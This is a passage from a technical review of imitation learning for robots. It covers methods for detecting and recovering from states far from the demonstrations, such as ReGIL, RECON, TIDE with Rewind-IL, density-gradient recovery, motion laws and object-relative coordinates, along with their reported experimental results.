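ILID needs no interaction with the environment, but its archive must contain trajectories that pass through the unfamiliar states and later reach states like the expert's. Random movement may produce such trajectories in a maze, but it is unlikely to reassemble a dropped stack of blocks. The archive must therefore provide the coverage that the demonstrations lack, though its data are easier to collect.

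A retrieval policy could store the kept steps alongside the expert's steps, which would give it actions that lead back to the demonstrated path. No weighting of the original demonstration could provide such actions. Yue and colleagues did not test this use.

### Practising from a single demonstration

A robot with one demonstration and no archive can create its own recovery data. *ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) first has the robot copy actions from the matching part of the demonstration. To find that part, ReGIL takes the demonstrated frames most similar to the current image and picks the latest, which favours progress through the demonstration. It then aligns the robot's last few frames with the demonstration up to that point, allowing for differences in speed.

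Some of these copied attempts succeed by slightly different routes, and ReGIL stores them as extra demonstrations. The robot then switches to reinforcement learning. Its reward is the negative of the alignment cost, averaged over recent frames. A cloning term keeps the policy close to the stored successes at first, then gradually fades.

ReGIL's reward has no lower limit, so it keeps falling as the images become less like the demonstration. Unlike DDT's reward, it can distinguish a far state from a farther one. But this is useful only if images more like the demonstration mean that the robot is closer to completing the task.

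A robot can also earn the maximum reward by standing still at a demonstrated frame, because the alignment can match all its recent frames to that one. Zhang and colleagues note that perfect replay earns this maximum, which is zero. The stored successes probably discourage standing still while the cloning term lasts. Once that term has faded, the policy depends entirely on this reward.

On a real arm, Zhang and colleagues tested reaching, opening, and inserting a plug into a cup, with 20 trials per task. When the target moved from its demonstrated position, ReGIL succeeded in 80.0% of trials and cloning in 40.0%. Cloning the stored successes without any reinforcement learning reached 68.3%. ReGIL succeeded in only seven more of the 60 trials than this, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.144). Most of the gain over cloning therefore came from collecting varied successes.

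Training on the real robot took less than an hour per task, including manual resets. In simulation, it took 300,000 steps on Meta-World and 500,000 on LIBERO. Each new task requires this training again. ReGIL also depends on copying the demonstration to produce some early successes. Without the guided phase, the policy failed on the LIBERO tasks in the comparison. In harder settings, copying may never succeed.

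### Exploring where return is possible

Practice is wasted in states from which the agent can't return and in states it already handles well. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RECON, a method that directs practice to the states in between. RECON learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what each action will lead to, and trains its policies mostly on episodes simulated with this model.

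Such methods often penalise a policy for entering states where the model is uncertain, so that it doesn't exploit the model's errors. But a policy that avoids those states never collects the data that would correct the errors. RECON therefore trains a second policy, the explorer, only to gather data. In a 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 15 stretches of ten steps, and the main policy acts for the rest.

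The explorer earns a bonus of 10UG, where U measures how much ten versions of the model differ in their predictions of what happens next, and G is a recoverability score between 0 and 1. To compute G, RECON runs the main policy for five imagined steps from the end of an imagined exploration. G is high if the last few steps look about as expert-like as the main policy's usual behaviour. The bonus is therefore large only where the model is uncertain and the main policy can still return.

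In RECON, a state is recoverable if the current policy can return from it to the demonstration, whereas DDT's theory requires only that some policy could. RECON's recoverable region can therefore grow as the policy improves.

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, which has the same cautious main policy but no explorer. They tested both on eight simulated tasks under action noise, delayed actions and changes such as altered friction. RECON did better in 19 of the 24 combinations of task and disturbance, did worse in four and tied in one. Some gains reflect a better policy overall. On Walker, RECON's return was 173 points higher than CMIL's in normal conditions and 171 higher with noise. Hopper is stronger evidence of recovery, because the two methods were nearly equal in normal conditions but RECON scored 596 to CMIL's 409 with delays. Neither method did well on the hammer task.

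RECON needs interaction with the environment for each task, starting with 5,000 random steps. The explorer also increased the number of stored parameters by 18% and slowed training by about 4% in a test on Walker.

RECON is designed to give the policy little practice in states far from the expert's path. In one maze, it moved exploration towards states just outside that path and away from distant ones. The score covers only the next five steps, so a state that takes 20 steps to return from will usually get a low score. Covering more steps made the score predict actual recovery better in that maze, but the predictions come from a model that is least reliable far from its data.

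## Detecting far states and steering back at run time

Every remedy in the previous section changes how the policy is trained. An engineer can also leave a trained policy unchanged and add a detector that flags far states and a controller that steers the robot back toward the demonstrated states.

### A threshold on distance

The simplest detector measures the distance d from the query state to the nearest demonstrated state and raises an alarm when d exceeds a threshold τ. In the straight-path example, every point on the path lies within 0.5 units of a demonstrated state, so τ = 1 would never cause a false alarm on the path. It would detect the agents at (2,10) and (14,0), where the Gaussian weights looked normal.

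*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses such a threshold to decide when a learner should ignore an expert. The agent learns simplified Atari games by trial and error, with recordings of an expert's states as extra guidance. For each state the agent visits, the method looks up the five nearest expert states, discards any that are not similar enough, and trains on one of the rest. If none is left, the agent learns from its own experience alone. On a version of Space Invaders, raising the required similarity from 85% to 97% increased the final score from 126 to 186.

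This check happens during training, when an agent that skips the expert can still learn from the game's score. A finished imitator has no such substitute, so an alarm at run time has to trigger something else, such as a stop, a call for help or a return manoeuvre.

Similarity percentages are easy to misread. If each of n coordinates runs from 0 to 1, two states can be at most √n apart, so 97% similarity means a distance of at most 0.03√n. But two random states are typically about 0.41√n apart, which counts as 59% similar. In these games the player may occupy a single pixel, so with an unweighted distance, a state with the player in the wrong place could count as a near-perfect match. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis therefore give extra weight to image layers with few active pixels.

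### Setting the alarm level

A sensible threshold is one that successful runs rarely exceed. *Conformal prediction* sets such a threshold, τ, using the largest d from each of n successful runs. With these n values sorted from smallest to largest, τ is the value in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms.

With 99 successful runs and α = 5%, τ is the 95th smallest value. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its largest distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds τ at most 5% of the time.

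The procedure needs no failed runs, but the number of successful runs limits how low the false-alarm rate α can be set. With ten runs, α cannot be below 1/11, or about 9%. The procedure also controls only false alarms, so a detector that misses every failure can still meet the guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, such as when a robot moves to a new kitchen.

### Detecting errors in new environments

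Few-shot imitators, such as the home robot in the AED study by Yeh and colleagues, are meant to work in new conditions. In a new home, even correct states differ from the training data, so distance from that data is a poor sign of an error.

Distance from the owner's demonstrations did not identify failures well either. One detector in the study compares the current image with the centre of the demonstration frames. The study scores detectors by AUROC, the probability that a failed episode gets a higher alarm score than a successful one. This detector scored below 0.5, worse than chance, in at least nine of 21 combinations of policy and task.

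Yeh and colleagues' proposed detector, PrObe, learns from examples of errors. To create them, the researchers ran a near-perfect controller on the task in the training environments and interfered at a critical moment, such as the grasp, so they knew the exact frame in which each error began. They also dropped, repeated and swapped frames at random so that PrObe would not treat every small irregularity as an error. PrObe tracks how the policy's internal features change over time and compares them with the policy's summary of the demonstrations.

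The tests of PrObe covered three demonstration-conditioned policies, including SCAN, in seven simulated tasks with 153 new environments. PrObe had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 21 policy-task combinations. Its AUROC was 0.91 for one policy closing drawers but 0.66 for another tidying a table, and it had trouble detecting subtle errors such as a drawer left slightly open. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so these scores don't give the false-alarm rate at any particular threshold. The evidence on detection delay is a plotted example in which the error probability PrObe predicted rose within five frames of the error.

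Yeh and colleagues also tried to correct errors in a button-pressing task. After an alarm, the arm moved to a safe position above the table and the policy resumed. With PrObe as the detector, success rose only from 80.6% to 82.2%, a gain much smaller than the spread in the results. A badly timed alarm can ruin a run that would have succeeded, and with a less accurate detector, success fell to 71.7%.

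### Comparing successive plans

Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewind-IL*, detect failures without measuring distance at all. At every step, many robot policies plan a whole sequence of upcoming actions. The plan from one step ago and the new plan overlap, and if nothing unexpected has happened, they should nearly agree. The alarm signal, called TIDE, is the mean squared difference between them:

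TIDE = average of (old planned action − new planned action)²,

taken over every overlapping time step and every coordinate of the action. If a cup slips from the gripper, the policy may switch from carrying to reaching, and TIDE jumps.

Zheng and colleagues use conformal prediction on ten successful runs to set the alarm level, with α = 0.1%. However, they apply it to single frames instead of whole runs, which weakens the guarantee. A 30-second run at 30 frames per second has 900 frames. If each frame had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 59% of successful runs would have at least one. The measured rate was far lower, probably because large values come in bursts.

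They tested the detector on a real two-armed robot in six tasks, such as putting a hammer in a drawer. The policies had learned each task from 50 demonstrations by ordinary imitation and did not use the demonstrations at run time.

| Detector | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TIDE | 92% | 2% |
| FAIL-Detect | 91% | 34% |
| Random network distillation | 91% | 41% |
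| Distance to the nearest cluster | 72% | 53% |
| Distance from one fitted Gaussian | 81% | 65% |

The other four detectors measure how unfamiliar the situation is. Random network distillation, for example, trains one network to copy another's output on familiar inputs, then flags an input as unfamiliar when the copy is poor. The last two detectors apply a distance threshold to the policy's embeddings. They compared the robot's state with ten successful runs instead of all 50 demonstrations, which may explain some of their false alarms.

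TIDE raises far fewer false alarms than the methods it was compared with, but its detection rate is probably based on few failures, since the policy failed in only four to nine of 20 undisturbed attempts per task. TIDE detected every failure in five tasks but only half of those in towel folding, where the policy's plans vary even in successful attempts. The alarm threshold also has to be chosen carefully. TIDE's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm, was 0.95 at α = 0.1% but only 0.51, barely better than guessing, at α = 5%. Plans change briefly whenever the robot moves on to the next part of a task, and at the lower threshold set by α = 5%, these changes trigger false alarms.

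Zheng and colleagues do not report how long detection takes. They count a failure as detected if TIDE crosses the threshold at any point in the run, even if that is too late to help.

A policy can also be consistent and wrong. Suppose the agent at (2,10) in the straight-path example plans by copying the rest of the demonstration from the nearest state. Its plan is "right, right, stop". One step later, at (3,10), its plan is "right, stop", which matches the rest of the old plan. TIDE is therefore zero, and the agent stops ten units from the goal without triggering an alarm. A distance threshold would detect this failure immediately. The theory behind TIDE allows such cases because it shows that the signal stays small near the demonstrations if the policy is smooth there, but not that it must grow elsewhere.

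The detectors also need different data. TIDE needs successful runs of each task for calibration. PrObe needs many labelled failures for training, but in a new environment it needs only demonstrations.

### Climbing towards denser demonstrations

After an alarm, something has to choose the way back. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, treat the density of the demonstrations as a hill and have the robot climb it. Their recovery action is

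π_R(s) = η∇ρ(z), with z = E(s).

Here E is a network that turns a camera image into a position z, ρ(z) is the estimated density of demonstrated positions at z, and η sets the step size. The gradient ∇ρ points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. The robot carries out a blend of this action and the action of a cloned policy π:

ρ̄π(s) + (1 − ρ̄)π_R(s),

where ρ̄ is the density squeezed to between 0 and 1. There is no separate alarm, because the recovery action gains weight as the density falls.

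A direction is useful only if the robot can compute which command moves it that way. Reichlin and colleagues therefore train E so that E(s′) = E(s) + a, where s′ is the state that follows action a. Each action then shifts z by a, so the gradient can serve directly as an action. They trained E on six recordings of the arm moving around its workspace, 1,741 steps in total. The approach suits commands that move the gripper a short way in a straight line, but not motor torques, whose effect depends on the robot's speed and posture.

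The gradient becomes tiny far from the data. For a single Gaussian bump of width σ centred on μ,

∇ρ(z) = ρ(z)(μ − z)/σ².

The distance in this formula grows as the robot moves away from the centre, but the density shrinks much faster. With σ = 1, the gradient is strongest one unit away. It falls to about 5% of that strength at three units and about 3 × 10⁻²¹ of it at ten, so the robot would stand still there.

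Taking the gradient of the logarithm of the density removes the problem, because the factor ρ(z) disappears. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²) in the straight-path example, the result is

∇ log Σ exp(−d_i²) = 2 Σ w_i (s_i − z),

where the w_i are the same weights that the kernel average applies to actions. At (2,10), averaging the demonstrated actions with these weights moved the agent right. Averaging the difference vectors with them points straight down to the path, and at (14,0) it points left, back to the goal. The demonstrated actions do not contain the way back, but the demonstrated positions do.

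Reichlin and colleagues may in fact have used the logarithm of the density. With their published settings, the formula for ρ̄ gives the cloned policy 98% of the weight even where the density is zero, so the recovery action would never take over. The same settings work as intended with a log-density, which can be strongly negative.

Neither version accounts for obstacles. If a wall stood between the agent at (2,10) and the path, the gradient would still point straight down, and the agent would push against the wall. DDT caps its reward to avoid the same problem.

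Reichlin and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that had to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one. With 120 demonstrations, the cloned policy succeeded in 25% of 20 trials, and adding recovery raised this to 55%. When they pushed the gripper in a random direction at the start, the success rate was 10% without recovery and 70% with it. They did not report how far they pushed it, and they placed the cylinder where the cloned policy could normally succeed. In a second task, where the arm had to push the cylinder across the table, recovery raised the success rate only from 20% to 25%.

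The method handles objects that move during the run poorly. The density depends on where the cylinder is, and the network estimates the density from the first image of the episode, because later images show the gripper and the estimate would follow it. If someone moves the cylinder later, the recovery action pulls the gripper towards the old location while the cloned policy may be moving it towards the new one.

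### Returning to a checkpoint

When TIDE raises an alarm, Rewind-IL sends the robot back to an earlier point in the task. Before deployment, a vision-language model picks out moments in the demonstration videos when a step is clearly complete, such as just after a grasp. For each of these checkpoints, the system stores the policy's embedding from the most typical demonstration.

While the robot works, the system compares the robot's current embedding with every checkpoint. A checkpoint counts as passed once the similarity has peaked and then not improved for 30 steps. After an alarm, the system returns the arm to the joint positions commanded at the peak, discards the old plans and tries again.

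In the main test, a person disturbed every run, for example by reopening a closed drawer, until part of the task had visibly failed. The table gives average success over the six tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

| Detector and recovery | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| TIDE, return to checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| FAIL-Detect, return to checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
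| TIDE, return only until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |

Where the robot backed up to mattered more than which detector it used. Replacing TIDE with FAIL-Detect lowered performance by about nine points in disturbed runs. Backing up only until the alarm cleared removed nearly all the benefit, because the robot stopped at a point that led to the same failure again.

The return requires little knowledge of the dynamics, since the arm only has to reach a stored set of joint positions. But the arm moves there directly, so the path must be clear. Zheng and colleagues suggest retracing recent movements or using a motion planner in cluttered spaces.

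Returning the robot to a checkpoint does not put the objects back where they were. If a drawer has been reopened, the scene resembles an earlier checkpoint, so the system can switch to that one and repeat the step. If a cup has rolled to a new place, the scene may match no checkpoint. The arm then goes back to a familiar posture in an unfamiliar scene, and the original policy has to continue from there. LIBERO-Recover includes this kind of failure in its harder levels. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to check the scene before the robot returns.

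### Motion laws that always reach the goal

Control theory offers rules of motion that provably reach a goal from any starting point. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Motion Policy*, fit such a rule to a single demonstration. For the position x of the gripper and a goal x*, the velocity is

ẋ = Σ γ_k(x) A_k (x − x*).

Each matrix A_k describes the motion in one part of the demonstration. The weights γ_k are positive, add up to one, and depend on which part the gripper is closest to. A similar rule controls the gripper's orientation.

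The fitting procedure allows only matrices A_k for which A_kᵀP + PA_k is negative definite, where P is a fixed positive definite matrix. This condition makes V = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), a weighted squared distance to the goal, shrink at every moment. In one dimension, if one part of the rule reduces the distance to the goal at a rate of 100% per second and another at 20%, any blend reduces it at a rate in between.

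The guarantee therefore holds for any weights. In a far state, the weights γ_k may concentrate on the wrong part of the demonstration, as attention can, but the gripper still reaches the goal because every movement being blended leads there. A kernel average lacks this guarantee because it blends fixed actions.

However, the guarantee covers only the robot's arrival, not its route. In a pouring task, a robot using a fixed version of the rule sometimes swung round in a large circle or headed towards the table when it started on the unfamiliar side of the pot. Elastic Motion Policy reduces this problem by bending the demonstrated route to fit the scene. It tracks the relevant objects and attaches the ends of the route to the objects' new positions while preserving the route's local shape. It then refits the rule, about 30 times per second.

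Li and colleagues compared it with a rule of the same type that moves and rotates as a whole with the target object. Each entry is the number of successes in ten attempts on a real robot arm.

| Method and scene | Placing a book | Pouring cubes | Packing objects in a box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elastic, as demonstrated | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Fixed shape, as demonstrated | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Elastic, objects moved | 8 | 9 | 7 |
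| Fixed shape, objects moved | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Elastic Motion Policy handles a moved object well if the tracker can follow it and its new position still allows the same kind of movement. It needs no model of the object's physics, but the arm must be able to carry out the velocities it receives. The rule ignores joint limits, so a bent route can be out of reach. The method also includes a term that deflects the motion around obstacles. In a demonstration of this, the arm carried a book over a bottle that the system treated as a sphere 18 cm across.

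*POIL* follows the path more closely. It tracks ten points on the useful part of an object, such as a mug's handle, and finds the moment τ* in the demonstration when the points were closest to their current positions. It then gives each point i the velocity

v_i = ẋ*_i(τ*) + η(x*_i(τ*) − x_i),

where x_i is the point's current position and x*_i(τ*) is its position in the demonstration at that moment. The first term copies the demonstrated velocity, as Retrieve and Play copies an action. The second adds a pull along the difference vector. Finally, the controller finds the single rigid movement of the gripper that best fits all ten velocities.

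With η = 0.5 per step, the agent at (2,10) in the straight-path example would go to (3,5), then (4,2.5), then down towards the goal at (4,0). It would rejoin the path only near the end. A larger η would bring it back sooner.

*POIL* proves convergence only for the final phase, when the last demonstrated position is the nearest. The proof assumes a rigid object in a fixed grasp. Under these conditions, the object turns to the correct orientation from almost every starting orientation. The exceptions are a few cases, such as an exact half-turn about one of its main axes.

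One experiment tested the control law from starting positions outside the region where the demonstrations began. All policies received the exact positions of the points and moved the object directly, without an arm. The table gives success rates over 100 trials.

| Policy (demonstrations) | Placing a cube | Inserting a mug | Reshelving a book | Hanging a bag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *POIL* (1) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
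| Point Policy (50) | 100% | 84% | 57% | 100% |
| Point Policy (1) | 54% | 25% | 31% | 45% |
| Instant Policy (1) | 100% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

Point Policy uses behaviour cloning. With 50 demonstrations, it succeeded in every trial that started near them, so its failures here come from distance. Instant Policy, a demonstration-conditioned network trained on a large synthetic dataset, did almost as badly from nearby starts, so distance explains little of its failure.

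Testing with perfect tracking and no arm makes *POIL* look better than it is. With the full system in simulation, it hung up a mug that was lying on its side in 39 of 50 trials. Seven of the 11 failures came from misidentifying the handle and three from finding no usable grasp. On a real arm, with a person placing the mug in the gripper, it succeeded in six of ten trials.

Because *POIL* tracks the held object, it can correct for a mug that twists in the gripper. A dropped mug is harder to handle, because the robot would have to choose a new grasp, and the experiments used only one grasp per run. The system adapts the path to the rack before the movement starts, so it would not adjust if someone moved the rack afterwards.

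### Planning with a learned cost

A planner can return to demonstrated states on its own if it has a measure of how good each outcome is and a model of what its actions do. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents MPAIL, a method that learns this measure from demonstrations. MPAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's movements from the agent's and rates movements higher when they look like the expert's. Because the agent strays from the expert's path during training, the classifier also learns from states off that path.

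At each step, the planner samples many action sequences around its previous plan and uses the model to predict where each leads. It weights each sequence in proportion to exp(−C/λ), where C is the sequence's total cost and λ controls how strongly the weights favor low-cost sequences. It then averages the sequences using these weights. A second network estimates the cost after the planned steps.

Han and colleagues trained a simulated car on four demonstrations from near (0,0) to (10,10), in metres. They then started it anywhere in a 40-by-40-metre square, facing in random directions. MPAIL, which uses a planner to choose actions, reached the goal area from many more starting positions than GAIL, which learns a similar cost but uses an ordinary policy network to choose actions. The planner looked at most three metres ahead, so the learned cost must have been useful for steering well outside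 the demonstrations.

MPAIL could use a rough model of the car that left out the simulator's skidding and suspension. When it also had to learn the model, it still did better than GAIL from distant starts but took longer routes, probably because the learned model was also less reliable there.

On a physical model car with a single recorded drive, the average distance from the recorded path was 0.17 m for MPAIL and 0.56 m for GAIL. Planning with GAIL's learned cost function lowered the distance to 0.37 m, so planning helped even with a cost function trained for another purpose. Each figure comes from the method's best five laps. The test measured how closely the car followed the path, but not whether it could return from far away.

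The learned cost can also become uninformative. In the real-car experiment, costs ranged only from about −0.022 to −0.018, compared with −3 to 3 in simulation. If all sampled sequences have nearly the same cost, they get nearly equal weights, so their average is close to the previous plan and the car continues much as before.

The experiments with MPAIL involved no movable objects. To recover a dropped block, the planner would need a model of how the block slides and tips when the gripper touches it, which is much harder to supply than a rough model of a car.

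## Describing states relative to objects

Some states are far from the demonstrations only because of the coordinates that describe them, so a robot does not always have to steer back. If the description gives positions relative to objects, a demonstrated scene that has only changed location is no longer new.

### A cup moved by 30 cm

Suppose a gripper and a cup lie on one line, with positions measured in centimetres from the robot's base. In the demonstration, the cup is at 50. The gripper starts at 20, moves right in steps of 10, and closes when it reaches the cup. Later, the cup is at 80 and the gripper at 70, so the scene is the demonstration's third state shifted by 30 cm. The table compares this new state with each demonstrated one.

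| Demonstrated gripper, cup | Action | Distance in absolute positions | Cup minus gripper | Distance in relative position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 50 | right | 58.3 | 30 | 20 |
| 30, 50 | right | 50.0 | 20 | 10 |
| 40, 50 | right | 42.4 | 10 | 0 |
| 50, 50 | close | 36.1 | 0 | 10 |

With absolute positions, the nearest state is the last one, so Retrieve and Play closes the gripper 10 cm short of the cup. With the relative position, the third state matches exactly, so the gripper moves right and then closes on the cup.

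The actions also need to be relative. If the recording stored "go to 50" instead of "move 10 right", the gripper would move away from the cup even after a correct match.

The relative position here is between two things in the same scene, whereas the difference vectors of Pfeifer and colleagues are between the current state and a demonstrated one. Using relative positions helps only if the reference object moves. In the straight-path example, the goal is fixed, so measuring positions from it subtracts the same amount from every state, and the agent at (2,10) is still ten units from the path.

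### Two transformations for behaviour cloning

Doshi, Bagatella and Coros (2024), in *Problem Space Transformations for Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning*, tested this idea on ordinary cloned policies. They define a policy as generalising if its error is low in arbitrary states outside the data. A state x is outside the data if Ω(x), a smooth density fitted to the demonstrated states, is below a threshold ε. Since Ω depends on the coordinates, the same scene can be outside the data in one description and inside it in another.

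A good state description lets the demonstrations cover as many as possible of the states the robot will meet, while keeping enough information to recover the expert's action. Describing every state as zero would give perfect coverage, but the policy would be useless because it couldn't distinguish states that require different actions.

One of the two transformations uses the *end-effector frame*, which expresses the action and the pose (position and orientation) of every object relative to the gripper. The gripper's pose is then always zero, so it is left out of the state. If the task has a fixed target, the designer may have to add it as an extra object, because otherwise the policy would have no input that gives the target's location.

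The other transformation adds *clipping*. If an object's position p, as seen from the gripper, is farther away than λ, clipping replaces it with

λp/|p|.

Capping the distance at λ keeps the direction to the object, on the assumption that exact positions matter only close to the gripper. Suppose only the cup moves, to 80, while the gripper is at 40. The relative position is 40, which never occurred in the demonstration. With λ = 10, however, relative positions of 40, 30, 20 and 10 all become 10, and the expert moved right in every demonstrated state with that description.

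Doshi and colleagues compared the descriptions on three simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target, moving a block to a fixed position, and placing a tool's loop over a peg. They trained each policy on 100 or 200 demonstrations, then tested it with objects that started outside the demonstrated area. In the block-moving task, that area measured 30 by 14 cm, and they extended it to 93 by 30 cm for the tests.

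All three descriptions worked about equally well inside the demonstrated area, and all lost performance outside it. Clipping did at least as well as the alternatives, and sometimes much better, with both a plain network and a diffusion policy. In the block-moving task, a plain network using absolute positions failed just outside the area. Using the end-effector frame extended its range only slightly, while clipping let it succeed far outside the area.

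The end-effector frame alone probably helped so little because the gripper started every test in the same place. Moving the object therefore also changed the object's position relative to the gripper. These tests resemble the case where only the cup moves, which is the case clipping handles.

The evidence from a real robot is much weaker. From starting positions outside the demonstrated area, the policies moved the T-shaped block closer to its target by an average of 3.9 cm with absolute positions, 2.9 cm with the end-effector frame and 5.0 cm with clipping. Even the best policy covered only 21% of the distance, and each average comes from 15 attempts with a single trained policy.

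Choosing λ involves a trade-off. If the expert slowed down 20 cm from the cup, a policy with λ = 10 could not tell when to slow down. In the block-pushing simulation, small values made the diffusion policy worse even inside the demonstrated area, while large values removed the benefit outside it.

These policies did not use demonstrations while acting, but a retrieval policy could apply the same transformation to the query and the stored states before comparing them. It would still need demonstrations near the query in the new coordinates. For example, if the cup were to the left of the gripper, its clipped position would be −10, and the demonstration contains no similar state.

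### One-shot imitation as pose estimation

If only the relation between gripper and object matters, a robot can imitate a demonstration by reproducing that relation. Vitiello, Dreczkowski and Johns (2023), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning: A Pose Estimation Perspective*, reduced one-shot imitation to this step. Let G_t be the gripper's pose at moment t of the demonstration, O the object's pose then, and O′ its pose now, all written as matrices. The new gripper pose is

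G′_t = O′O⁻¹G_t.

The factor O′O⁻¹ is the object's movement between the two scenes. If the cup has moved 30 cm, the whole trajectory moves 30 cm, and if the cup has turned, the trajectory turns with it. The robot estimates this movement from one image taken before the demonstration and another taken before the attempt, so it needs no 3D model of the object.

Any error in the pose estimate carries over directly to the trajectory. To measure the effect, Vitiello and colleagues replayed demonstrations about 1,500 times on a real arm, starting the gripper slightly out of position, and calculated the pose errors that would cause the same offsets. Average success over ten tasks fell to about 50% with a position error of roughly 2 cm or a rotation error of roughly 2°.

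Such a small rotation error matters because the estimate is relative to the camera. With the camera 80 cm away, a 2° error can move the trajectory by 2.8 cm. The experiment shifted the gripper without tilting it, so it may understate the harm from rotation errors.

In the full test, the robot averaged 78% success across the ten tasks with the best pose estimator, compared with 56% for DOME, an earlier one-shot method that uses a wrist camera. Success varied widely between tasks. The robot grasped a can in every attempt but inserted a plug in only two of ten. In simulation, the same estimator's errors averaged 9.8 cm and 9.4°, large enough that most tasks should have failed. Vitiello and colleagues explain that position and rotation errors often partly cancel each other.

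Average success across the estimators also declined as the object moved away from its demonstrated position, because the camera's viewing angle changed. This change affects the estimator that supplies the formula's input, although the formula treats all positions alike.

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to many tasks with a system called MT3. MT3 retrieves one demonstration using the task description and the object's shape and pose, aligns the gripper with the object, and replays the recorded velocities. With one demonstration for each of 1,000 tasks, it succeeded in 78.25% of attempts at those tasks and 68% of attempts at 100 further tasks with unfamiliar objects. In a smaller comparison, MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than cloned policies with 50.

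About two-thirds of MT3's failures on the 1,000 tasks came from choosing the wrong demonstration, separating the object badly from its background, or misjudging its pose. MT3 makes these errors before the replay begins and cannot correct them afterwards. *POIL* avoids this weakness by tracking points on the object throughout the movement.

### Editing one demonstration in segments

A single transformation is not enough when a task involves several objects. Suppose the robot must put the cup on a shelf, and the cup has moved 30 cm but the shelf has not. Shifting the whole trajectory by 30 cm would bring the gripper to the cup, but the robot would then release the cup 30 cm from its place on the shelf.

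Qian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OneDemo*, split the demonstration into segments and tie each one to its own *anchor*, the object or location that its movement refers to. A language model proposes the order of the segments and their anchors from a record of the demonstration. For each segment, a trained network then chooses how many steps of the recording it covers and how to correct its movement. The edited gripper pose is

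G′_t = A ΔT A⁻¹ B G_t,

where B shifts the segment by the anchor's displacement, A is the anchor's current pose, and ΔT is the learned correction. In the shelf example, B is 30 cm for the grasping segment and zero for the placing segment.

The network learns by trial and error in simulation and is rewarded only for completing the task. This is easier than learning every motor command, because each episode involves only a few decisions. On 15 Meta-World tasks, OneDemo reached its best performance after an average of 53,700 simulator steps. The table gives success rates from Qian and colleagues, including those for the tasks where OneDemo did worst.

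| Task | Untrained timing, shift only | Learned timing, shift only | Learned timing and correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 15 tasks | 67.3% | 89.7% | 92.7% |
| Closing a box | 57.6% | 66.8% | 83.6% |
| Soccer | 60.0% | 73.6% | 75.2% |
| Pulling with a stick | 22.8% | 45.2% | 56.8% |

Most of the gain came from learning when to move from one anchor to the next. The correction mattered more for precise tasks. For example, it raised success from 32.1% to 81.8% when two simulated arms had to thread an object.

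Within a segment, the commands do not change in response to events. Qian and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on Soccer and Stick Pull to this, since the robot benefits from adjusting continually in those tasks. If the ball rolls away mid-segment, OneDemo continues the planned movement.

A cloned policy trained on OneDemo's output can respond at every step. On nine two-armed tasks, such policies succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the same kind trained on an existing generated dataset. The training data cover many starting arrangements, but Qian and colleagues kept only successful runs, so the data probably include few recoveries from mistakes.

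### Choosing the right relation

Relative coordinates help only if they are measured from the right object. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compared absolute and relative positions in agents that learned games by trial and error rather than from demonstrations. Shifting the whole scene in a set of Atari games reduced the performance of agents using absolute positions by 44% to 50%. Agents using positions relative to the player lost at most 5%, which reflects chance, since the shift did not change their inputs.

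In a game of tag, Derstroff and colleagues varied the reference point used to describe positions. The agent made 22.4 catches per episode with positions relative to itself and 20.7 with positions relative to its target. It made 1.8 with absolute positions, 1.4 with positions relative to a fixed landmark, and 0.7 with positions relative to an irrelevant moving object.

Even when the reference is the right object, aligning the whole object may be too coarse. MT3 aligns whole shapes, so it can miss a kettle's small spout and approach from the wrong side. *Task-Critical Part Alignment Improves Imitation of Object Interactions* (Hadjivelichkov, Ægidius and colleagues, 2026) instead aligns only the part of the object that comes close to the tool in the demonstration. Together with a better filter for false matches, this improved success by 13.8% over aligning whole objects. The robot collided less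 often but acted on the wrong part of an object more often, particularly with reflective objects.

A robot can sometimes infer the reference point from the demonstration. A hand opening a door moves in an arc, so its acceleration points towards the hinge. Ding, Wang and Fitzgerald (2025), in *TReF-6*, search for the point p that best fits the directions of acceleration, by maximising

S(p) = −(1/T) Σ |(p − x_t)/|p − x_t| − ẍ_t|,

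where x_t is the hand's position and ẍ_t its acceleration. A vision-language model then names the feature at that point so that the robot can find it in a new scene. The method needs a curved path or a change of speed. If the hand moves straight at constant speed, ẍ_t is zero and every point scores −1.

Leaving out absolute positions can also remove information the policy needs. A cup 30 cm farther away may be out of the arm's reach even though its position relative to the gripper looks familiar. Qian and colleagues shift each segment with its anchor but do not automatically rotate it, partly because a rotated movement can require a posture the arm cannot adopt.

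### When the object's position is wrong

The accuracy a robot needs depends on the task. *Towards Accurate End-Effector Localization for UMI-Style Robotic Manipulation Teaching* (2026) describes simulated replays with deliberate position errors. Peg insertion and stacking deteriorated first, with errors of millimetres, while wiping and rearranging objects tolerated errors of up to about 7 to 10 mm.

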